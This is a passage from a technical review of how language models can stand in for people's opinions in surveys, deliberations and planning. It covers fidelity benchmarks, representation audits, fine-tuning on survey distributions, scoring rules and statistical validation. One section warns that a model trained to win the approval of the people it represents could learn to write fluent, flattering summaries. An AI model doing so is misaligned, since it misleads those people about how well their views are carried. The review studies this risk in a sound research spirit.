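In this test, the model first receives a group's demographic profile and some of its real answers. For example, it might learn that 70% of young urban women in the United States find emotional bonds with pets completely acceptable, and that 40% are neutral about bonds with fictional characters. The model then predicts what percentage of the group chose each option on a question the model hasn't seen, such as whether bonds with AI chatbots are acceptable. Software compares the prediction with the group's real answers.

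The framework assesses a model's accuracy, adaptability (whether its predictions improve with more information about a group) and representativeness (whether it does equally well for different groups). Zarinah Agnew, the organisation's research director, says the aim is to find out where models fail and which communities they systematically misrepresent.

This is closer than a bare persona prompt to how a careful builder would work, because the model has real answers from the group to reason from. Testing adaptability is especially useful, since a proxy that makes the same prediction with and without those answers is relying on a stereotype. The announcement describes a pilot, gives no model scores and doesn't specify a baseline. An obvious baseline would be to predict that every group answers the way participants did overall, and another would be to copy the group's answers to the most similar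 question.

The framework can't support one of its intended uses, an agent that negotiates for a single person, because a model could predict a group's percentages perfectly without being able to predict which member holds which view. For that use, the framework's makers describe a "Volitional Turing Test", which an agent would pass if its choices were indistinguishable from the person's own.

### Whether a short list represents everyone

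When a proxy has to reduce many people's concerns to a short list, the list needs a different kind of score. In *Question the Questions*, De, Gelauff and colleagues (2025) studied deliberations in which participants proposed questions for an expert panel that had time for only a few. They built an audit based on *justified representation*, an idea from voting theory.

If n people share a list of k questions, a group of n/k people is large enough to deserve one of them. The list fails if such a group exists and would all be better served by the same missing question than any of them is by the list. Let uᵢ(q) be how well question q serves person i, and let vᵢ(W) be how well the best question on list W serves that person. The list fails if there is a group S of at least n/k people and a proposed question q for which

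min uᵢ(q) > max vᵢ(W), over everyone i in S

The *JR value* is the size of the largest group neglected in this way, divided by n/k. Suppose 40 residents can ask the housing firm four questions, so a group of ten deserves one. If 12 residents asked about night-time noise and the list ignores it, the value is 1.2 and the list fails. If only six did, the value is 0.6 and the list passes.

De and colleagues audited 12 sessions on US political reform and AI.

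| How the list was made | Range of JR values | Sessions with a value above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of participants' questions (average) | 1.08–1.46 | 12 |
| Moderators' choice | 0.74–2.23 | 6 |
| GPT-4o's summary questions (average of 100 lists) | 0.55–1.05 | 3 |
| GPT-4o's best list of the 100 | 0.28–0.58 | 0 |
| Best choice of participants' questions | 0.24–0.53 | 0 |

In the worst case, the moderators' list left a group of about 60 of the 293 participants unrepresented, though a group of 27 was large enough to deserve a question. The last two rows have the best scores partly because the researchers chose those lists for their low JR values. GPT-4o's average is the fairer comparison with the moderators, and it was lower than theirs in 10 of the 12 sessions.

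The audit's weak point is how it measures what people want. Software scores how well a question serves a participant by how close its meaning is to the question that participant proposed. On a public set of paired questions, a duplicate pair got a higher similarity score than a non-duplicate pair about 87% of the time. Lists chosen with one similarity model also passed when the researchers checked them with two others. But nobody asked the participants whether they felt represented, and someone who proposed a question about cost may have cared more about fairness.

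A council could run the same audit on a proxy's summary of residents' letters, checking positions instead of questions. It would have to check separately for small groups, because a list can pass while leaving out nine people out of 40. The audit would also leave out the tenants next door, since it covers only people who submitted something.

### A scorecard

A proxy needs to pass only the tests that its intended use requires. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) applies this principle to eleven tests of synthetic respondents, and warns that a synthetic survey could get the average willingness to switch right but mix up the reasons for it. The builder should therefore fill in a row of the scorecard before running the proxy.

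| Purpose | Required fidelity | Measure | Baseline | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a group's average view | Item-mean | Gap between the two averages | Average from an earlier or wider survey | Gap between two random halves of the human sample |
| Show the range of views | Distributional | Earth mover's distance, plus the error for each answer | Distribution from a wider population | Distance between two random halves of the sample |
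| Compare two groups | Distributional, within each group | Error in the gap between them, with its uncertainty | Assume that the groups don't differ | The same gap measured in a second human sample |
| Speak for one person | Individual | Correlation of departures from the average, with its sign, plus average error | The item mean, and the same model without the person's documents | The person's answers when asked again |
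| List people's concerns | Coverage of positions | JR value, plus a search for rare positions | A random list | The best list drawn from people's own words |
| Survey fewer people | Depends on the estimate | Reduction in uncertainty | The small survey without a proxy | A survey of everyone |

The last row is based on *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, which found that a twin can closely resemble people without making estimates about them more precise.

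When accuracy has both a baseline and a ceiling, one figure can combine them:

skill = (proxy − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

A skill of 0% means that the proxy matches the baseline, and 100% means that it reaches the ceiling. In Twin-2K-500, the twins' accuracy was 72.65, the baseline's was 75.56, and the ceiling, people's accuracy in matching their own earlier answers, was 81.63. The twins' skill was therefore −48%, even though a developer could truthfully advertise them as 89% as accurate as people themselves.

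## Training a model to represent people more faithfully

Nobody had trained the model behind those twins to predict survey answers, but a builder can fine-tune a model on real people's answers. What the model learns depends on what the training rewards. With the most obvious reward, it learns to give the typical answer every time.

### One right answer or a spread of answers

Suppose 70% of a town's tenants would accept a three-storey building and 30% would object. The model's developer could give it one point whenever its answer matches that of a tenant picked at random. If the model outputs "accept" with probability q, its expected reward is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), which is highest when q = 1, meaning the model always outputs "accept".

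The alternative is to compare the model's whole distribution of answers with the tenants'. The usual measure is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*,

D(p‖q) = Σ p(a) ln(p(a) / q(a))

where p(a) is the share of people who give answer a and q(a) is the model's probability for it. The divergence is 0 when the two distributions match. It equals the cross-entropy loss minus a number that depends only on the people, so training that lowers one also lowers the other.

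| How often the model says "accept" | Expected reward for matching a tenant | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| 99% | 0.70 | 0.78 |

A model earns the highest matching reward by leaving out the objectors, whereas the divergence is lowest when the model represents them at their 30% share.

Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on US survey data and tested it on questions from other surveys. The earth mover's distance between predicted and real answers was 0.173 before fine-tuning. Training on each group's most common answer lowered it only to 0.163, while training on the full distribution of answers lowered it to 0.106. Repeating each answer in the training data in proportion to its frequency worked almost as well (0.107),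 so a builder who has only a list of individual answers can train on those directly.

### Training on surveys

The training data, SubPOP, contains 3,229 Pew survey questions and the answers of 22 groups of Americans, such as Southerners, Hindus and people with incomes below $30,000. Suh and colleagues trained four models on it. Compared with each model's best prompt, training reduced the distance by 32–40% on about 500 other Pew questions and by 34–42% on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs. The largest model, Llama-3-70B, still had a distance of 0.094 on the Pew questions, about three times the 0.031 that comes from sampling error among real respondents.

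The gains carried over to groups missing from the training data. SubPOP has no age groups, yet training closed about 45% of the gap between prompting and that sampling error for the four age groups tested, nearly the same share as for the groups SubPOP does contain. Llama-2-7B also learned to use the group labels. After training, its predictions for one level of education fitted people with a similar level better than people with a very different one, which wasn't the case before training.

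But pollsters have surveyed older Americans for decades, and models are trained on a great deal of text about them, so older Americans are less new to a model than tenants beside a bus depot are. Suh and colleagues could score the age groups only because survey answers existed for them, so their results can't show how well the method works for a group that nobody has surveyed.

More data of the same type would help slowly. Training on a quarter of SubPOP gave 72–78% of the improvement from training on all of it, and the trend suggests that Mistral-7B would need 25 times the full dataset to reduce its distance from 0.096 to 0.07.

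#### Losing the differences between groups

A distribution-matching loss can also fall a long way without the model learning how groups differ. On the earlier street, 60% of tenants and 40% of homeowners favour four storeys. A model that ignores the group labels and predicts 50% for both has a KL divergence of only 0.02 for each group, so learning the difference would lower the loss very little.

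Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation*, found this failure in a small model, Qwen3-4B, which they trained on 174 Pew questions. Their remedy rewards each answer by how much the model underuses it for a particular group:

reward for answer a = share of the group that gives a − share of the model's answers for that group that are a

If 70% of tenants accept three storeys but the model's simulated tenants accept 90% of the time, the next "accept" loses 0.2 points and the next "object" gains 0.2. The researchers add this adjustment to the reward for matching the individual respondent, and use a cumulative version of it for answers on an ordered scale. The table shows results on 65 questions the model had not seen. The last column shows how closely the model's group differences correlate with people's, where a group difference is how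 far a group's answers depart from the overall answers.

| Training | Exact matches | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Correlation of group differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.5% | 0.120 | 0.23 |
| KL divergence | 45.9% | 0.031 | 0.06 |
| Matching reward | 53.5% | 0.103 | 0.31 |
| Matching and group rewards | 53.1% | 0.088 | 0.33 |

KL training gave by far the best distributions but nearly erased the differences between groups. The new reward is a compromise, and it does only slightly better than the matching reward alone. It is unclear why Suh and colleagues' models kept the group differences when the KL-trained model here mostly lost them. Suh and colleagues' training set had about 19 times as many questions, which may have mattered, but the two studies also used different models and measures.

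#### Restoring variety

Training on people's answers can undo flattening if there is enough data. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) measured variety by the chance that two answers to the same prompt are identical. For the 70/30 tenants, this is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. The researchers fine-tuned four small models on three large surveys. Before fine-tuning, three of the four gave identical answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did, and afterwards all four came close to the human rate. The researchers also proved that the difference between the model's and people's chances of a repeat can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence.

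A model that reverses the split, with 30% accepting and 70% objecting, also has a repeat rate of 0.58. Variety alone is therefore a poor target, as Ahn and colleagues found with fine-tuned twins.

A model can predict the distribution of answers to every question perfectly and still simulate people whose answers contradict each other. For example, a simulated tenant could reject a three-storey building but accept a five-storey one. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) addresses this by combining a model of each question's answers with a model that proposes complete questionnaires. Consistent answers matter to anyone who wants to know which residents would accept a whole package of changes.

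### Training on experiments

*Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced Socrates, the model family from the previous section that explained very little personal deviation. The paper's dataset, SocSci210, contains 2.9 million answers from about 400,000 people in 210 US experiments. Each example gives a person's traits, the version of the experiment they saw and a question, and the model predicts their answer.

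On 40 experiments kept out of training, the distance between predicted and real distributions fell from 0.205 to 0.151 for the 14-billion-parameter version. Kolluri and colleagues report that this is 13% better than GPT-4o, which scored 0.174. But GPT-4o scored 0.161 when its prompt included five examples from similar questions, so adding examples closed much of the gap without any training.

Accuracy for individuals fell at the same time, from 72.9% to 69.5%. The drop has the same cause as in the table of 70/30 tenants, where a model that copies the spread of answers matches a random tenant 58% of the time, and one that always says "accept" matches 70%. The researchers also tried *contrastive training*, which shows the model a person's real answer next to someone else's and rewards it for preferring the person's own. This raised accuracy to 74.0% but reduced the distance only to 0.181. A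 builder therefore has to decide before training whether to match the group or the individual, as with the scorecard.

Training transferred much more easily within a familiar experiment. For an 8-billion-parameter model, it reduced the distance from 0.219 to 0.063 on unseen versions of known experiments, and from 0.224 to 0.114 on unseen questions. If the council had already surveyed residents about one site plan, a model trained on their answers might predict reactions to a revised plan fairly well, but would probably do worse on a new crossing.

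All of these experiments used closed questions and American participants. Results also vary widely by task. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) reports that Centaur, a 70-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 160 psychology experiments, explained from just under 10% to over 90% of the variation in people's behaviour. Centaur performed poorly when Peng and colleagues tried it as the basis for their digital twins, though they say this may be partly due to how they formatted their questions.

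### Training representatives for a group decision

An early attempt to train stand-ins for individuals dates from 2023. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, used data from 2,290 people in the United Kingdom who had discussed political questions in groups of three to five. Each person wrote an opinion, an AI mediator drafted a group statement, each person criticised the draft, and the mediator revised it. The researchers trained models to write each person's criticism from the question, the person's opinion and the draft. No person or question appeared in both the training and the test data.

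They argue that a representative needs to lead the group to an outcome the person would value as much as the one they would have reached themselves, but doesn't need to reproduce the person's words. The revised statements scored clearly worse for the people represented when untrained models wrote the criticisms than when the real criticisms were used. With trained models, the scores were about the same as with the real criticisms.

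These scores are a second model's estimates of how much each person would agree with the final statement, not ratings from the people themselves. A third model compared the statements directly. When only one person's criticism was replaced, its comparisons showed little difference between trained and untrained stand-ins, probably because the mediator tended to ignore unusual criticisms. Jarrett and colleagues list human validation as future work.

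In one of their examples, a participant supported a wealth tax but feared that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The trained 1-billion-parameter model generated simple agreement with the draft, while the 30-billion-parameter model reproduced the worry about people leaving. Both models were given the participant's opinion, so the task was to apply a known view to a new draft. The task is harder for the planner's stand-in when a letter doesn't mention the proposal at all.

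### Training on text by members of a group

Many groups have no survey data but write to one another online. Gerard and Volkova (2026), in *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, use this text to train models for communities such as eating-disorder support forums, where asking members to rate answers could do harm. For each new post, their method finds similar earlier posts and maps the replies the community accepted to points in a space where similar replies lie close together. It then trains the model to prefer replies that fall in the crowded parts of that space.

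In a test on Reddit forums where members had voted, they preferred the more crowded of two replies 57–72% of the time, depending on the forum. A model trained on such votes picked the preferred reply 65–80% of the time. For the eating-disorder forums and other communities without such paired comparisons, judges preferred the method's replies to those from ordinary fine-tuning on the same text in 54–58% of comparisons.

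Gerard and Volkova warn that acceptance isn't endorsement, because it also reflects moderators' power and who feels able to speak. The method also rewards replies for resembling many others. This favours the typical view, so a stand-in could hide differences within a community, as with the matching reward. *VASTU* (2026) tested prompted and fine-tuned models on 15 online communities and found that the models struggled to recognise what each community values.

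The table summarises how far each approach transfers.

| Training data | New questions | New groups | Groups with no survey data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey distributions (SubPOP) | Yes, in US surveys | Yes, for familiar demographic groups | Unknown |
| Experiments (SocSci210) | Better spread, but lower accuracy for individuals unless training is contrastive | New people in the US; other countries untested | Unknown |
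| Criticisms of draft statements (Jarrett and colleagues) | Yes, according to other models | New people, if each has written an opinion | Needs no survey, but needs each person's own words |
| Community text (Gerard and Volkova) | New posts in the same community | Needs new text for each community | Possible, if members write to one another |

None of them would help much with the tenants next door, who have left neither survey answers nor text.

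### How training can go wrong

#### Memorised surveys

A model may score well because its pretraining text contained the results. Peng and colleagues see this weakness in earlier tests of digital twins on known surveys and experiments. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) acknowledges that its model may have been trained on summaries of the 2022 survey it was used to predict. Suh and colleagues looked for questions that appeared in both their training and test sets, but that check can't detect what was in the model's pretraining text.

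The cleanest safeguard is to predict answers that people haven't given yet. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) does this in a preregistered study with versions of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on respondents from 2024 or 2025. The models simulated 1,271 respondents answering new questions for a 2026 survey.

#### The right voice with the wrong views

A 200-word letter may state its position in ten words, so a model rewarded for predicting every word gets most of its reward for matching tone, spelling and habit. It could sound exactly like the resident behind the depot and still get the number of storeys wrong.

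The reward can target content instead. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) compares its Turing-style reward with two others. One rewards the model for assigning a high probability to the person's real reply. The other uses a second model to judge whether the simulated reply makes the same points as the real one, and penalizes unsupported additions. For a proxy, the judge should also check the direction and strength of opinions separately, since these drifted most when models restated opinions.

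#### Approval from the wrong people

Gerard and Volkova used language models as judges, after checking them against three outside experts per community. Such judgments can show whether a reply sounds authentic to outsiders, but a model that misportrays a community reproduces outsiders' idea of what is authentic.

Approval from the people being represented is better evidence, but it isn't a safe reward either. Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, had 12 people in the UK correct AI agents meant to represent them on household energy, a process Fell calls an "overtrust engine". Most came to believe that their agents represented them well, and some felt the agents expressed their preferences better than they could. The people and their agents then responded to the same new scenarios in a separate survey. Agreement was mixed, and the agents' answers were more similar to one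 another, more decisive and more abstract than the people's.

Fell's participants corrected a written description, not a model's weights. But a model trained to win their approval would learn to do whatever earned their trust, including writing fluent and flattering summaries. Corrections are more useful as training data if people answer a question before they see the model's answer. The builder can then reward the model for matching the person's answer, so the person's opinion of the model doesn't affect the score.

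### A proposed design for stand-ins that read documents

Most of this work trains models to predict people's survey answers from their traits. The planner's assistant has to infer people's views from documents, so it should be trained to do that. The design below is a proposal, and none of the projects above tested it as a whole.

1. **Find people who can answer.** Choose past or current decisions similar to the one at hand, such as other housing schemes, and recruit affected people with their consent. Include people who never wrote to anyone.
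2. **Record their answers and hide them.** Ask each person about specific proposals before they see any model output, and ask some of them again later to find the test-retest ceiling.
3. **Collect what a stand-in would have had.** Use only documents that existed before the interview, each with its row of the source log. Mark cases where a document states the answer outright, because those test reading and not inference.
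4. **Thin some of the records.** Remove documents at random from some cases, so that the model also practises on folders that don't contain the answer.
5. **Ask for probabilities.** The model states a probability for every possible answer and cites the passages it relied on.
6. **Score the probabilities against the hidden answers.** Keep whole places, people and questions out of training for the final test.

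#### Choosing the score

Step 6 needs a *proper scoring rule*, a way of scoring stated probabilities under which a model gets its best expected score by stating what it really estimates. The Brier score qualifies. Suppose the true chance that a resident accepts five storeys is p and the model states q. Its expected Brier score is

2(q − p)² + 2p(1 − p)

Lower is better, and only the first term depends on q, so the model does best by stating q = p. A reward of q points when the resident accepts and 1 − q when they don't would be improper, because it has the same expected value as the matching reward and pushes q to 0 or 1.

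*SanSi* (2026) shows how to build the Brier score into reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and receives rewards. The method subtracts the model's stated probability from the usual reward of 1 or 0, so a confident mistake lowers the reward more than a hesitant one. In all three training runs, the method produced better-calibrated probabilities than ordinary supervised training, with about the same accuracy.

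#### Adding abstention

A simple scoring rule can make it worthwhile for a model to abstain when it is unsure. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives a model 1 − t points for a correct answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If the model has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is p − t, so it should answer only if p is above t. When a wrong answer is nine times as bad as failing to give a correct one, t is 0.9, the same threshold as in the resuscitation example.

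In practice, models learn this badly. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that training with a fixed penalty sets a single threshold in the model, so a developer whose stakes change generally has to retrain it. Stating the threshold in the prompt should avoid this retraining, but in the studies reviewed in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), some models trained that way hardly responded to the stated threshold, and others ended up abstaining every time.

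It is probably better to train the probabilities and leave abstention to ordinary software. Averaging an abstention rule over many thresholds gives a reward for accurate probabilities. Suppose a model states confidence c, and the software accepts its answer whenever c is above t. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, the rule gives a reward of c − c²/2 for a correct answer and −c²/2 for a wrong one. If the answer has probability p of being correct, the expected reward is pc − c²/2, which is highest at c = p. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) proves a general version of this result, in which some thresholds can count for more than others. A model trained this way can be used for decisions about both trees and intensive care without retraining, because only the software's threshold changes. The main evidence against this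 approach is a study in the same review, in which models trained for one severe penalty did better than using an external threshold. A builder with a single high-stakes use might therefore prefer to train for that use.

A model may be highly confident that a particular person wants safer crossings only because 90% of people do, so high confidence alone doesn't justify a claim about that person. The software should also run the model without the documents. If the probability hardly changes, the answer belongs under "people in general".

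#### Which parts have evidence behind them

| Part of the design | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Training on people's real answers | Good for group distributions in US surveys, weak for individuals |
| Keeping both people and questions out of training | Jarrett and colleagues did this, but other models judged the results |
| Inferring views from documents | Mixed: news predicted some opinions of its audience, but Facebook posts did not reliably help with personality |
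| Training probabilities with a proper scoring rule | Better calibration on questions with a known answer |
| Abstaining below a threshold | Works in theory; mixed results on factual questions |
| Thinning records to teach abstention | Untested |

The number of people needed is also unknown. In SocSci210, learning levelled off at about 10% of participants, or roughly 190 people per experiment, but those people all answered the same questions. Training on residents with different documents and different building sites would probably require more people.

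A builder can run the first five steps with an untrained model and score the result before paying for training. If the model does no better with the documents than without them, the answers may not be in the documents, and the money would be better spent on interviews.

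## Validating a proxy when few or none of the people can be asked

Interviews would settle most doubts about a proxy, but people tend to build one because interviews are hard to get. The scores in the last two sections all come from people who answered surveys. We have no such answers from a patient in a coma, a tenant who never opens the door, or someone who will live in the flats in 2090, so the proxy is most useful where there are no answers to check it against.

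The checks a builder can run depend on whether they can reach a small sample of the group, a similar group, the same group at a later date, or nobody.

### A small sample of the group

Suppose the council wants to know how many of the 10,000 people in the district around the depot support the plan. A proxy predicts a yes or no for each of them, and 62% of the predictions are yes. The council also picks 100 of the 10,000 at random and asks them. The proxy had predicted that 60% of those 100 would say yes, but only 45% do.

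The proxy was 15 points too high where the council could check it, so the best guess is that it is about 15 points too high overall, and that real support is 62 − 15 = 47%. This method is *prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed for machine-learning predictions of any kind:

corrected estimate = proxy's average for everyone + average of (person − proxy) among those asked

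On average, the second term cancels the proxy's bias, however large it is. This holds only if the people asked are a random sample of the same population and nobody tuned the proxy on their answers.

How precise the estimate is depends on how the proxy and the people disagree. With n people asked and N predictions, its standard error is

√(variance of (person − proxy) / n + variance of the predictions / N)

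With 10,000 predictions, the second part hardly matters. In the first part, each person's gap is 0 if the proxy was right, −1 if it predicted yes and the person said no, and +1 for the reverse. If an average gap of −0.15 comes from 15 disagreements, all of −1, the variance is 0.15 − 0.15² = 0.1275 and the standard error is about 3.6 points. If it comes from 45 disagreements, 30 of −1 and 15 of +1, the variance is 0.45 − 0.15² = 0.4275 and the standard error is about 6.5 points.

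| Method | Estimated support | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 answers alone | 45% | 5.0 points | 35–55% |
| Corrected proxy, 15 disagreements | 47% | 3.6 points | 40–54% |
| Corrected proxy, 45 disagreements | 47% | 6.5 points | 34–60% |

In the last row, the council would have done better to ignore the proxy. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this with a weight, λ, that controls how much the estimate relies on the predictions:

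estimate = people's average + λ × (proxy's average for everyone − proxy's average for those asked)

A λ of 1 gives the 47% above, and a λ of 0 gives the plain 45%. The best λ is the covariance between predictions and answers divided by the variance of the predictions. It is 0.75 with 15 disagreements and about 0.13 with 45. With 45 disagreements, using the best λ reduces the standard error from 6.5 points to 4.9, about the same as the standard error from the answers alone.

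But the builder has to estimate λ from the same few answers, and a poor estimate makes the result less precise. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) proved that for normally distributed data, the tuned estimate is more precise than the human answers alone only if the predictions correlate with those answers at more than 1/√(n − 2). This threshold is 0.10 for 100 people and 0.21 for 25. It is only a rough guide for yes-or-no answers, but the proxy with 45 disagreements has a correlation of 0.12, which is barely above the threshold for 100 people.

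Real proxies often add little to the answers people give. If a proxy explains a share R² of the variation in people's answers, combining it with n real answers makes them worth about n / (1 − R²). The Columbia digital twins correlated with people at 0.20 on average, so R² is 0.04, and 100 answers would be worth about 104. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, tested the method on 83 outcomes from two large US surveys, using census records for more than three million people. When estimating averages, conventional statistical models trained on survey answers added the equivalent of 7–12% more respondents, while language models added less than 3%. The language models were small or fairly old, but they needed no earlier survey answers. On people's ratings of their own health, GPT-5-mini did about as well as a conventional model trained on 1,000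 people.

In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) report gains of at most 13% and 14% from two other projects. They also ask whether a researcher with enough human answers to measure the proxy's bias would be just as satisfied with those answers alone. The council probably would be, since 13 more interviews would help as much as the proxy.

The correction also can't fix a biased sample. If the council had to approach 400 people to get 100 answers, it would correct the proxy toward the views of people willing to answer surveys.

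#### When the sample is tiny

With five answers, the council can't estimate the proxy's bias. It could instead count the proxy as a fixed number of extra respondents. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as worth r respondents if its average squared error equals that of r people picked at random. On 961 questions from older surveys, the 16 models tested were worth between 6 and 23 respondents each, with Claude Fable 5.2 at the top. On 250 poll questions asked after the models' training had ended, the range was 7 to 49.

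Being worth 23 respondents is less impressive than it may sound. On an evenly split yes-or-no question, the typical error of a 23-person poll is about 10 points. But that is still useful to someone with five answers. The pooled estimate is

(n × people's average + r × proxy's estimate) / (n + r)

and in tests on surveys that had not been used to set the weights, 5 real respondents became worth about 29, and 100 became worth 123.

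For the district, with n = 100 and r = 23, this gives 48%. Unlike the corrected estimate, it keeps part of the proxy's 15-point error, because r reflects how well the proxy did on other questions. That accuracy may not carry over to a new question or population. Half of the best model's squared error came from its worst tenth of questions, and the model was worth only 13 to 17 respondents in surveys of populations underrepresented online.

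A council that can afford 50 interviews per question should ask 50 people every question. Combined with Claude Fable 5.2, their answers were worth 81 respondents per question, while asking 100 people half of the questions each and having the model predict the rest was worth 72.

### A similar group

Suppose nobody will survey the tenants beside the depot, but researchers have surveyed tenants near six other building sites. The proxy's developer can test how well it works on a new site by leaving out whole groups, which means training or tuning it on five sites, predicting the answers at the sixth, and repeating this until each site has been left out once. Holding out random individuals instead would be too easy a test, because the proxy would already have been trained or tuned on their neighbours' answers.

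Suppose the six errors are 4, 5, 7, 8, 9 and 12 points. If the depot is another site of the same kind, its error is equally likely to take any rank among the seven. It then has a 1 in 7 chance of being the largest, and so about an 86% chance of being no more than 12 points. A proxy estimate of 62% support among the tenants would justify a claim of "between 50% and 74%". With 19 comparable sites, the same argument would give 95% confidence.

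Tan and Zrnic (2026) turn this reasoning into a formal method in *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability*, and also allow for sampling error in the surveys. They demonstrate the method on questions from a US election survey about how warmly people feel toward various groups, using 33 results from the previous wave to measure the model's errors. Intervals that treated the model's answers as real data were far too narrow and missed the true averages. The method's wider intervals contained the true averages about as often as intended.

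The method depends on *exchangeability*, which here means having no reason in advance to expect the new group's error to be larger or smaller than the others. Absent groups often fail this condition. The six sites have survey data because their tenants were willing to answer, and the depot's tenants may not be. The builder can't test the assumption on the depot without the missing answers.

Memorisation can also make a model's errors on a famous survey a poor guide to its errors about the residents of an unknown street. Bang and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 345 respondents on 21 questions from the General Social Survey, compared with 13 to 79 on six other survey programmes. They suspect that the General Social Survey results were in its training data.

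#### Carrying a correction over

A builder can also use the similar groups to correct the proxy. *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) tested this with six models and 60 survey questions in 12 countries. For each question, Zerhoudi measured the models' average error in seven countries and subtracted it from their estimates for the other five. The average error in those five fell from 19.4 points to 12.9. Subtracting errors measured on unrelated questions made the estimates worse.

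The correction helped much more when the models' errors were similar across countries. It removed 12.3 points of error on the third of questions where the error varied least between the seven countries, but only 1.9 points on the third where it varied most. So if a proxy was 10 points too high at all six sites, subtracting 10 at the depot is reasonable, but if it was 10 too high at three sites and 10 too low at the other three, those errors give no useful correction for the depot.

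The comparison group can also be the whole population. Suppose a town survey finds 45% support, while the model predicts 60% for the town and 68% for its tenants. Adding the model's 8-point gap to the survey's 45% gives 53% for tenants. Bang and colleagues tested this correction on 20 groups in US polls. It made Claude Fable 5.2's estimates worth as much as answers from 116 members of a group, up from 27, and putting the real overall result in the prompt raised this to 163. Assuming that each group matched the population was worth 15. These were familiar groups, such as women and Republicans, so the gain for tenants beside a depot could be much smaller.

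### The same group later

If the group will answer a survey next year, the builder can publish the proxy's predictions now. This rules out memorised answers and stops the builder from adjusting the method after seeing the results.

*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* tested GPT-4.1 as a stand-in for residents of Baltimore and the surrounding county. The researchers gave the model each person's answers to 258 questions from 2025. In July 2026 they registered its predictions for 22 questions that were not in the 2025 survey. They then compared the predictions with the answers of 1,161 residents.

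The model ranked the questions by average answer fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71. Two simple baselines calculated from the 2025 answers reached only about 0.2. The model was even better at predicting which questions would separate city from county residents (0.88), but it could not do this for conservatives and liberals (0.08). The spread of its answers also differed significantly from people's on 20 of the 22 questions. It predicted that 85% of residents walked a few times a week, when 16% did, and that 75% wanted to stay in their current home, when 30% did.

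Its largest errors concerned particular streets and the local housing market, and most of what the planner wants from a proxy is local information like this. It also predicted that only 4% of residents would know nothing about a neighbourhood called Homeland, but 56% said they knew nothing about it.

Change over the year explains little of this, because the average answers to 44 repeated questions fell in almost the same order in both years (a correlation of 0.98). An earlier survey can therefore predict people's answers better than a proxy can. Bang and colleagues found that a poll result from a few weeks earlier was as informative as asking 286 people, compared with 18 to 86 for models without access to it.

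#### Forecasts of future opinion

In a similar test, the builder takes a model whose training text ends in, say, 2021 and has it predict the answers to a 2026 survey. Web search must be off, and the developer must not have trained the model on later text. The builder should also compare the predictions with a baseline that assumes nothing changed after the last survey before 2021, because opinions often move slowly and a model can score well just by repeating old results.

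If a model beats this baseline over five years, that is some reason to trust its forecasts about five years ahead. It is weak evidence about the model's accuracy for 2090, because the kinds of events that change opinion over several decades may not have occurred in the test period.

Even a perfect result would show only that the model can forecast opinion, mostly among people who were already alive in 2021. It wouldn't show the interests of people not yet born, who, as noted earlier, might be content with whatever the council chose. A structural engineer would be a better source on whether the building will keep them safe and dry.

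### Nobody

#### Checks that need no human answers

Even without answers from the people a proxy represents, a builder can look for signs that the proxy must be wrong. Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2025) propose three checks for this early stage in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* They tried the checks on 160 claims that a fact-checker might review, such as claims about abortion or immigration. Models from 2023 and 2024 rated how harmful each claim could be to particular groups, answering as a man, as a woman, or from a neutral or average viewpoint.

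*Logical consistency* requires the average view to lie between the views of the groups that make it up. If the simulated men rate a claim 3 and the simulated women rate it 5, the average cannot be 6. Only 20% of 64 combinations of model, prompt and topic passed. In the rest, the supposedly neutral view was more extreme than both the men's and the women's.

*Stability* requires the same prompt to give similar answers after a minor model update. Across three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, released within about seven months, the simulated men's ratings of claims about Black Americans rose by 2.05 points. Even the ratings of harmless statements such as "A circle is round" changed significantly.

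The check for *agreement with expert expectations* uses cases where the answer is hardly in doubt. Men and women should agree on harmless statements, such as the one about the circle, and, according to earlier research, differ on abortion. All three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Amazon's Titan wrongly produced a difference on the harmless statements. GPT-4, Llama 3 and Mistral Large showed no significant difference on abortion. No model met both expectations, and none passed all three checks.

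Neumann and colleagues also collected some human ratings, which suggest that a model's errors on the easy cases indicate how it will err on others. The GPT-3.5 models, which invented differences in the easy cases, also tended to exaggerate real ones elsewhere, and the models that showed no difference on abortion understated differences on other divisive topics. Newer models may pass more often, but the checks are easy enough to run on any of them.

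#### Why a pass is not enough

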